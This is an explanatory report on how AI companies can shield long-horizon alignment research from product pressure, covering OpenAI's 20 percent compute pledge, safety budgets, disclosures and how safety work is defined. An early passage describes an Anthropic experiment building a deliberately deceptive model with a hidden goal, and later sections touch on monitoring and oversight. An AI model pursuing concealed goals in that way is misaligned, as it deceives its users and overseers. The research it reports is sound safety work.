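# How long-horizon alignment research in AI companies can be protected from product pressure

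## What needs protecting, and from what

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Some of it serves models that a company is about to release, while some concerns systems that nobody has built yet and may take years to produce usable results. Much of this slower work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, because they control the computers and unreleased models it requires. The same companies are under pressure from launch dates, customers and rivals. Companies, funders and governments have tried several ways to keep the slower work going, from reserving computing power for it to giving a nonprofit or a trust control of the company.

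Most of the evidence comes from three companies. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a research laboratory and is still controlled by a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees who said they wanted to build a safety-first company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the analyst Nick Patience. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published estimates of chip use in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimate for each of the three companies is more than a million chips at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. DeepMind uses Google's own chips, which also have to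 supply Google's cloud customers and its other AI applications.

### Two kinds of safety work

Long-horizon alignment research aims to make future, more capable AI systems do what people intend, and the next release does not need its results. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project at Anthropic in which Evan Hubinger, a research scientist, was trying to build a deceptive version of Claude. The model would have one goal that its users knew about and a private one, which was to work "paperclip" into its answers as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the usual training method, in which human preferences steer the model, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume the answer, since training might destroy a naive deception as inefficient. Either result would have taught the company something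 about future systems without giving customers a reason to buy Claude 2, which Anthropic had released that July.

A second example is the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, which researchers call scalable oversight. Companies train models partly on human judgements of their output, and those judgements stop being useful once the output is too difficult for a person to check. One partial remedy is to have a model write critiques that help people notice flaws. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI reports some success with this but acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that greater machine intelligence can help to align systems far beyond human ability. A third example is interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its answers, hoping to detect aims that don't show in its behaviour.

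Release-bound safety work is the testing, filtering and monitoring that a particular model needs before or during its use. The testing includes red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Late tests may delay a launch, so product managers have a reason to staff this work. Even so, rapid development can leave too little time for it. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

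Near-term safety work and long-horizon alignment research overlap. Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers whose main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a future system able to do most of the work that people do. Still, the distinction matters when judging a company's record, because a company can spend more on safety every year while its long-horizon work shrinks.

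### What the research uses

Long-horizon alignment research most obviously needs compute, the computing power for training, running and studying models. Access to unreleased models is an almost equally obvious need, since questions about the most capable systems are hard to settle by studying last year's. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes alignment research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute as often difficult for independent researchers.

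Skilled people are also scarce, and those who can run alignment experiments on a large model can usually do well-paid product work. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some staff of Thinking Machines, a young AI company, were leaving because of "insane packages to return to OpenAI". Researchers also need uninterrupted time, because three reorganisations will end an eighteen-month experiment even if none of them reduces headcount.

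The last requirement is freedom to choose questions and publish the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance staff in 2024, told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company considered rigorous debate about AI risk crucial.

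### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products". He may have been criticizing particular executives, but product pressure can displace research even where every manager wants that research to succeed. This pressure comes from revenue, launch dates and rivals, which influence how a company assigns compute, people and time.

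Bryan Catanzaro leads research at Nvidia, and his teams cannot get enough chips even though the company designs them. He told Fortune (2026) that Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, would tell him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." The shortage involves no dispute about safety, and Huang's answer doesn't imply a low opinion of Catanzaro's work.

The same arithmetic applies at an AI company. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026) called compute the scarcest resource in AI and compared the company's capacity with its revenue. Capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, which is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year.

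Anthropic's prospectus allows a similar calculation. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. This average overstates the return on serving, because customers are paying for models that earlier research produced. But a finance department can still show it to a chief executive, and an alignment team has no comparable figure to offer.

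Research as a whole still gets a large share of compute under these conditions. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year went to training, research and internal use, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. But these figures include training the next product, and neither shows how much goes to alignment. Long-horizon alignment research has to compete for compute first with customers and then with the next model.

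Rising chip prices increase the cost of giving compute to research instead of products. In April 2026 an hour on one of Nvidia's newest chips cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. A team that kept 1,000 such chips busy for a year would use capacity worth about $24 million at the earlier price and $36 million at the later one, an increase of almost half for the same research. Products can lose their compute too. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free capacity for coding and business tools.

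The benefit of a safety result is much harder to estimate. It may arrive years later, or matter only if a certain kind of system comes to exist. OpenAI concedes that safety is "harder to measure, and thus harder to be optimized than capabilities". Safety research also helps competitors when a company publishes it for the whole field to use, as OpenAI does. The public gains from this, but the company pays the full cost of work that also benefits its rivals. Even a company that cares about safety therefore has reason to fund less safety research than the companies would collectively want.

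Staff accounts of how compute is allocated fit this picture, though most concern long-term research in general and include little about alignment. Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too little compute to test an idea. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this characterisation and said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of OpenAI's compute. Both statements may be true, because research on language models can itself be long-term and Chen gave no breakdown by field.

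Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, had expressed frustration at how little of Google's compute went to long-term research. The Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, also describes how Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after one of his teams had its compute cut. If a researcher of his standing can't protect his team's compute, a junior alignment team presumably has less chance of doing so.

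### The commitment problem

A company that foresees all this might promise in advance to set compute aside. OpenAI did so in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling superhuman systems. Such a promise makes sense when the company makes it, because it helps recruit researchers who care about the subject and the company doesn't have to give up most of the compute until later.

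The company has to decide whether to keep its promise every time it allocates resources, and each time managers weigh the promise against a specific concern, such as a launch, an outage or a rival's new model. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests. If a manager borrows research chips for two weeks in such a month, the product visibly benefits and nobody can measure any harm to alignment. The same reasoning will apply the next month, so the promise can lapse without anyone deciding to break it. Economists call it time inconsistency when a planner chooses the plan that looks best in advance but prefers a different one when the time comes to carry it out.

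Friar's figures show roughly how quickly the cost of reserving compute can grow. If OpenAI had promised a tenth of its compute to alignment research in 2023, the reserve would have been 0.02 gigawatts, which at $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt corresponds to $200 million a year. By the end of 2025, a tenth was 0.19 gigawatts, or about $1.9 billion a year. A fixed reserve of 0.02 gigawatts would still have cost about $200 million a year, but it would have shrunk to about 1 percent of the company's compute. These estimates are rough because they assume that research chips would have earned the average return.

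Competition between AI companies adds to the pressure. In September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Altman added that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs" but were worth it, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. But each man's proposals depended largely on the others acting too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will not slow down unless the industry does.

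AI companies can bind themselves for years when the other party insists on it. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion for computing between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can end the agreement only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Google can enforce those terms, whereas a research team normally has no contract that would let it enforce a promise from its employer.

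Still, companies have a good reason to keep their promises loose. Research programmes fail, and a company that could never move chips away from a failing one would waste them. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after the leadership refused him more compute and staff for a different line of research. People familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with him on the science. Outsiders cannot easily tell a refusal based on scientific disagreement from one prompted by a launch date.

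### The case for integration

OpenAI disputes the idea that alignment work does better at a distance from products. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with outsized caution, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from real use of the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Chen says that deployment speeds up feedback and adds rigour in research generally. Anthropic's founders reached a similar position by different reasoning, holding that a company cannot lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models.

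If this is right, a fully insulated laboratory would do worse work. It would study outdated models and might spend years on failures that never occur.

When OpenAI's post appeared, Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that it subtly tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His complaint concerns the burden of proof and leaves open whether deployment teaches researchers anything. That depends mainly on whether dangerous failures first appear in a mild form in systems already on sale. If they do, product use is probably the best source of data there is. But it would give little warning of a failure that appears only once a system can outwit its supervisors, and much long-horizon research exists to address that kind of failure. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models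 "useful but not definitive" for later ones. When it announced a grant to outside researchers, it also accepted that some blue-sky ideas "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

Others think there is little to protect. In 2024, Goldman wrote that prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, regarded the alarm over AGI as overhyped. A company that agreed with them would have no reason to keep a long-horizon programme.

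The argument for integrating alignment research with product work is a good reason to keep alignment researchers close to the newest models and to evidence of how people use them. It does not justify taking a team's chips for a product launch halfway through an experiment, or letting a communications department decide what the team may publish.

### Five questions for any protection

A protection may ring-fence a resource, reserving it for one purpose so that nobody can move it when priorities change, or it may work indirectly, through the people who make the decisions. Five questions help compare these arrangements.

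1. Which resource does it protect? A reserve of chips is no use to a researcher who may not publish. A board's power to stop a release may leave the division of compute exactly as it was.

2. Who can withdraw it, and how fast? A chief executive can usually cancel an internal budget in an afternoon, while changing a legal agreement takes the consent of somebody else. Formal procedure may count for little in any case: people familiar with Google told the Wall Street Journal that Sergey Brin, its co-founder, sometimes overrides the compute allocation process in favour of projects he thinks important.

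3. Can an outsider see a breach? Anthropic's prospectus runs to 335 pages. In it the company describes its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

4. What does a breach cost? The price may be a bad week in the press, the resignation of people whom the company needs, or a penalty that a court can impose. A breach that nobody outside can detect will often cost nothing.

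5. Does the protection grow with the company? Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the fourfold rate, a research budget fixed in dollars falls to a quarter of its original share after one year and to a sixteenth after two.

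## Reserved computing power: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI announced its 20 percent pledge on 5 July 2023, together with a new team called Superalignment that was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and they gave themselves four years. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Before relying on such a system, the researchers would have to train it on tasks too difficult for people to judge, search it for hidden faults, and test the whole procedure on models they had deliberately misaligned.

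### What OpenAI promised

The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. After introducing the team in the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected "many teams to contribute". These passages could leave a reader unsure how much compute OpenAI had promised, when it would provide it, and who would get it.

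Taken literally, "secured to date" means the pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. Few people repeated that phrase. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

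The schedule ended in July 2027 but set no instalments before then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, cites one person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the researchers how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

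The opening paragraph ties the compute to the team's effort, while the later one ties it to a problem that other teams might also work on. Neither mentions safety in general. OpenAI added that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that the pledge was not meant to cover those efforts.

The wording of the pledge matters a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, uses 100 units in the first year and triples its use every year. The numbers in the table are made up, but the growth rate is close to OpenAI's between 2023 and 2025.

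| Meaning of "20 percent" | Year 1 (100 units used) | Year 2 (300 used) | Year 3 (900 used) | Year 4 (2,700 used) | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, in equal instalments | 5 units (5%) | 5 units (1.7%) | 5 units (0.6%) | 5 units (0.2%) | 20 units |
| 20 units in all, mostly in the last year | 1 unit (1%) | 1 unit (0.3%) | 1 unit (0.1%) | 17 units (0.6%) | 20 units |
| 20 units every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (6.7%) | 20 units (2.2%) | 20 units (0.7%) | 80 units |
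| A fifth of each year's use | 20 units (20%) | 60 units (20%) | 180 units (20%) | 540 units (20%) | 800 units |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. The company uses 4,000 units over the four years, and the promise, read literally, commits it to 20 of them, or half of one percent. A promise of 5 percent of each year's use would have sounded much less generous but delivered 200 units, ten times as much.

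Leaving most of the compute until the end could have made sense. OpenAI's plan called for vast amounts of it only after the team had built an automated researcher, and a few dozen people might have struggled to use that much earlier. But the researchers would have needed to know the schedule to plan their experiments.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, whom he did not name because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They all said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's chips came out of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for a new project, but the same people said senior managers routinely refused the team's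 requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

If this account is right, the pledge never became part of OpenAI's process for allocating chips. The team had to apply for them like every other team, and the public promise gave it no priority.

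In December 2023, the team still published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages started. Five said the shortages grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortages had been there from the beginning. The reserve had depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues if the shortages began in November, but if they were there from the beginning, OpenAI had announced a reserve without setting one up.

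Leike is the most important named source. When he resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities (Fortune, 2024). He was more guarded about compute than the anonymous sources. He said that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "sometimes" struggling for compute, but he gave no percentage. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

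Almost two years later, in April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". According to the article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

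OpenAI disputes part of this. The researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI told The New Yorker was wrong. The relevant passage, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in his commentary *OpenAI #16*, contains no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure.

The reported share is hard to compare with the pledge because the sources gave a percentage of the company's compute, while OpenAI had promised a percentage of what it held in July 2023. For the invented company, 1 to 2 percent of the first year's use is 1 to 2 units. That is well short of the 5 units due under equal instalments, but it fits a schedule that delivers most of the compute near the end. In the second year, 1 to 2 percent would be 3 to 6 units, which is roughly what equal instalments require. The New Yorker's figure therefore cannot prove that OpenAI broke the narrowest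 reading of its promise, which gives it until July 2027 to deliver.

Still, the narrowest reading doesn't fit well with what happened. Nobody has described a plan to give the team its compute later, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after founding it. The two investigations may share sources, so there may not be ten independent witnesses. But their accounts are consistent with each other and with Leike's public statement that the team was short of compute.

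### The pledge restated

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. The first question in their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was actually devoting. The senators, too, left out the words "secured to date" when they described the pledge.

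Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He described it as a share of the compute that OpenAI "had secured", to be used over several years, and wrote that it had always been intended for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. The next day, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

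These restatements differ from each other and from the original. Kwon kept the 2023 base but replaced the four-year limit with an open-ended period. Altman gave no date for the base, so his post, read alone, would commit OpenAI to reserving a fifth of all the computing power it uses. That is the largest commitment in the table, and OpenAI would presumably have publicized it more if it had meant it.

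Both men widened the list of recipients. If anyone claims that the Superalignment team was owed all the pledged chips, OpenAI can fairly reply that it expected many teams to contribute from the start. But its statement about many teams concerned superintelligence alignment, while "safety efforts" also covers safety work on upcoming releases. When Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation, they called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. Under such a broad definition, OpenAI could meet the pledge with release work alone. The monitoring it introduced in 2026 might also count. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the computing power this requires at 20 percent,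 though the match with the pledge is a coincidence. This kind of relabelling affects money and staff as much as chips.

To check any version of the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which safety projects the company was counting, how much compute each had used since then, and which chips they ran on. Kwon's answer to the senators about the pledge included none of this information. OpenAI says it is keeping its promise, and the team's former colleagues say it never delivered. Both could be right if most of the compute went to safety work elsewhere in the company.

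### After the pledge

Other companies do not seem to have quickly copied OpenAI's pledge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of how an AI company might divide its chips, reviews earlier commitments of compute to safety. The only one it lists from an AI company is OpenAI's, from 2023. The review is brief, so this is weak evidence that there were no others.

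Anthropic took a different step in September 2026, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which treats compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Spending estimates from its prospectus roughly suggest that research and development takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, which would put safety's share of the total at about 4 percent.

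Anthropic's disclosure does not reserve any computing power for safety. The company could halve the share next quarter without breaking a promise, and a figure for one week in July may not be typical of the year. The single total for safety also doesn't separate long-horizon alignment research from safety work tied to releases. Still, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI told the senators, which makes it difficult for a competitor to argue that computing power used for safety can't be measured.

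Some people outside the companies want a commitment that starts later. In November 2026, ptd (2026) proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies promise a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, scores 169. ptd took the 25 percent figure from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety makes up at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost.

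The comparison with nuclear plants is loose, since that money mostly protects a plant with a design that engineers already understand. Such spending is more like safety work tied to a release than research into an unsolved problem. The trigger is a better idea, but a company that reaches 205 points will be as tempted to drop its promise as OpenAI was after 2023, and ptd concedes that government pressure may be needed.

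### What an enforceable reserve would specify

OpenAI's experience suggests several terms that a stronger commitment would need. The reserved share should be taken from a base that grows with the company, most simply all the compute used in each quarter. In Gan's main scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a safety share held at 5 percent brings twice as much compute after half a year without anyone having to ask for it. The cost also doubles, so a company would do better to promise a low share it can afford for years than a high one it will soon want to escape.

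Gan's model also gives a reason to use the compute early. A company divides its chips between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Danger rises as models become more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk, so knowledge gained earlier reduces risk for longer. Under the main assumptions, Gan finds that when the extra safety compute comes from customers, safety should get the most compute relative to customers near the beginning. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, this policy lowers it to 51 percent, and customers receive 11.5 percent less service during the period than they otherwise would have. These percentages follow from judgements fed into the model and are not forecasts. The argument for starting early depends only on the weaker assumption that safety knowledge lasts and remains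 useful, which some researchers would question if future systems turn out to be very different.

Companies might object that a fixed share wastes chips when research goes badly. Gan tests a version of this objection by comparing a constant share chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works with one chosen after they know. Gan finds that choosing early is only slightly worse, except where safety work also speeds up capability research. A company can reduce the waste further by reserving compute for alignment research as a whole. Managers could then close a failing project but would have to give its chips to another alignment project.

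A reserve also has to specify the hardware. Suppose a company's oldest chips do a quarter as much work per hour as its newest. Twenty hours on the old chips then give a team only as much computing as five hours on the new ones. Old clusters may also be unable to run the largest new models, which are often the ones alignment researchers most need to study. One solution is to give the reserve the same mix of old and new chips as the company's capability research.

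Good chips are of limited use to a team that has to wait for them. The Superalignment team could ask for more compute between quarterly budgets, but it had no right to receive any. A stronger rule would let alignment jobs start within a fixed time and protect them from interruption. Other teams could borrow idle chips, as long as the company recorded each loan and returned the same amount of computing time within the quarter. Unless that time had to be returned, other teams could use up the reserve during the next "code red".

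The company must also decide who gives up the compute. Taking it from customers can keep new models on schedule but reduces service from the current ones, while taking it from capability research delays the next model. That delay may be smaller than managers fear. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent of a company's chips would then slow it by about 5 percent, since the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.95. The slowdown would be larger if research speed depended more heavily on compute.

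Metering means recording how many hours each project used and on which chips. Gan cites earlier work showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving users. Safety research is harder to tell from capability research, partly because it can also make a model more capable. For example, training on human preferences helps align a model and also makes it a more pleasant product. A company could publish its definition of safety research before the first quarter begins and have somebody with no stake in the budget apply it to disputed projects.

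The reserve needs an owner, and no manager should be able to move its chips without that person's written consent. Sutskever seems to have played a similar role informally, and the protection ended when he stopped coming to work. A formal owner would need a successor and should not report to the executives who run products. The terms should also require that, if the team closes, its compute goes to other alignment researchers rather than back to the general budget.

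Finally, outsiders need audits that they can read. Anthropic set a partial precedent when it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff for a report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. That argument is weaker for an audit of a compute reserve, which could report the safety share, the mix of chips, waiting times and the number of refused requests without revealing how a company trains its models. Anthropic also plans to let embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to its systems and data, monitor measures such as its compute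 allocation.

An auditor could report that a company had taken chips out of the reserve but could not make the company put them back. That would require a law, a contract, or a board willing to overrule the executives.

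## Safety budgets and staff numbers

A company that reserves chips for alignment research still has to pay the researchers. A dedicated safety budget can cover their salaries, software and outside contractors, and extra computing time if the company has any to spare. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The other $5.32 billion covered everything else, from staff to marketing, and an audit of chip use would not show how much of that money supported safety.

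A safety budget is easier to erode than a reserve of chips. Companies usually set budgets once a year, so a team with a four-year project has to secure funding four times. Rising prices can also reduce what a budget buys, as when chip rental prices rose by almost half in early 2026. And some of the money may go unspent, because a team with funds for ten researchers may lose candidates to better-paid product jobs.

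A company can also meet a spending target by relabelling existing work. Suppose it has a research budget of $1 billion, spends $60 million on alignment and promises to spend 10 percent on safety. It can keep the promise without hiring anyone by reclassifying $40 million of its work on account security and content filters as safety.

### What the companies disclose

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A figure for safety spending would help investors judge how the company strikes that balance.

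Anthropic's prospectus doesn't appear to say how much the company spends on safety research. An earlier draft reviewed by Reuters also left this out, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In that draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware lists the main costs in the October filing as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, along with training the next Claude. Shareholders can therefore see that research and development spending grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but not whether safety spending grew with it.

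The omission may reflect the filing's audience more than the budget. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic's September blog post is more informative, because it includes an estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research compute in one July week. If the share was the same throughout the first half of 2026, and if it applied to all of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use, safety compute cost roughly $350 million in those six months. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since internal use includes work unrelated to AI research, and the figure excludes salaries.

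The company also gave a figure of 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called both figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The two figures probably differ partly because large training runs make up much of the research total. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model.

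OpenAI has published less information that an outsider could use. The company has closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply suggests that OpenAI had no team under that name whose members an outsider could count, though it doesn't prove that nobody there does such work.

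### Counts from outside

Former employees have supplied some of the missing numbers. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that departures had cut the number to about 16. His estimate is useful because he knew the people concerned, but he had left the company by then, and the total depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety rather than on the safety of current products.

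Counting papers avoids relying on one person's memory. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used automated classification on a large research database and estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI papers concerned safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities. A count of one company's papers would miss any research it didn't publish, and a team could raise the count by splitting one result into three papers.

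The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index instead of counting their staff. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies using evidence the institute had collected on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety. The panel could consider quality, which a headcount doesn't measure. However, the overall grades combine research with policies, governance and disclosure, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy while its alignment team shrank.

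### What counts as safety

These figures all depend on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions serves both alignment and sales, and so does training it on human preferences. Training it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent protects the public, and also protects the company from a scandal. Security staff who stop thieves from copying a model prevent its misuse and guard a valuable trade secret. Interpretability can more plausibly be counted as long-horizon research, although engineers may use the same tools to find out why a product misbehaves.

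The choice of definition can affect the result more than any plausible change in staffing. The table shows an invented company with 1,000 researchers and engineers, whose work stays the same from row to row.

| What the company counts as safety | Safety staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon alignment research, including interpretability | 50 | 5% |
| Long-horizon research, release testing and refusals | 140 | 14% |
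| Long-horizon research, release testing, refusals and instruction-following | 200 | 20% |
| Long-horizon research, release testing, refusals, instruction-following and security | 300 | 30% |

News reports differed on what Anthropic's July estimate covered. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) listed alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means watching systems already in use, so a reader of the Bloomberg report could reasonably conclude that none of that compute went to research on future models.

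Projects that serve both safety and capabilities are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's rule covers projects split evenly between the two, and a project that is mostly about safety presumably still counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule for audited disclosures, under which work with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities. Much scalable oversight research would count as capabilities under that rule, because a method for supervising difficult work can also help train a better model.

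The definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is strict because it is meant to slow AI progress even if companies reframe their work to escape it. Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities than let a capability project pass as something else. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting capability research, but they would make a poor measure of a safety budget. For example, a group of mathematicians working on alignment theory might cost several million dollars a year in salaries and use almost no compute.

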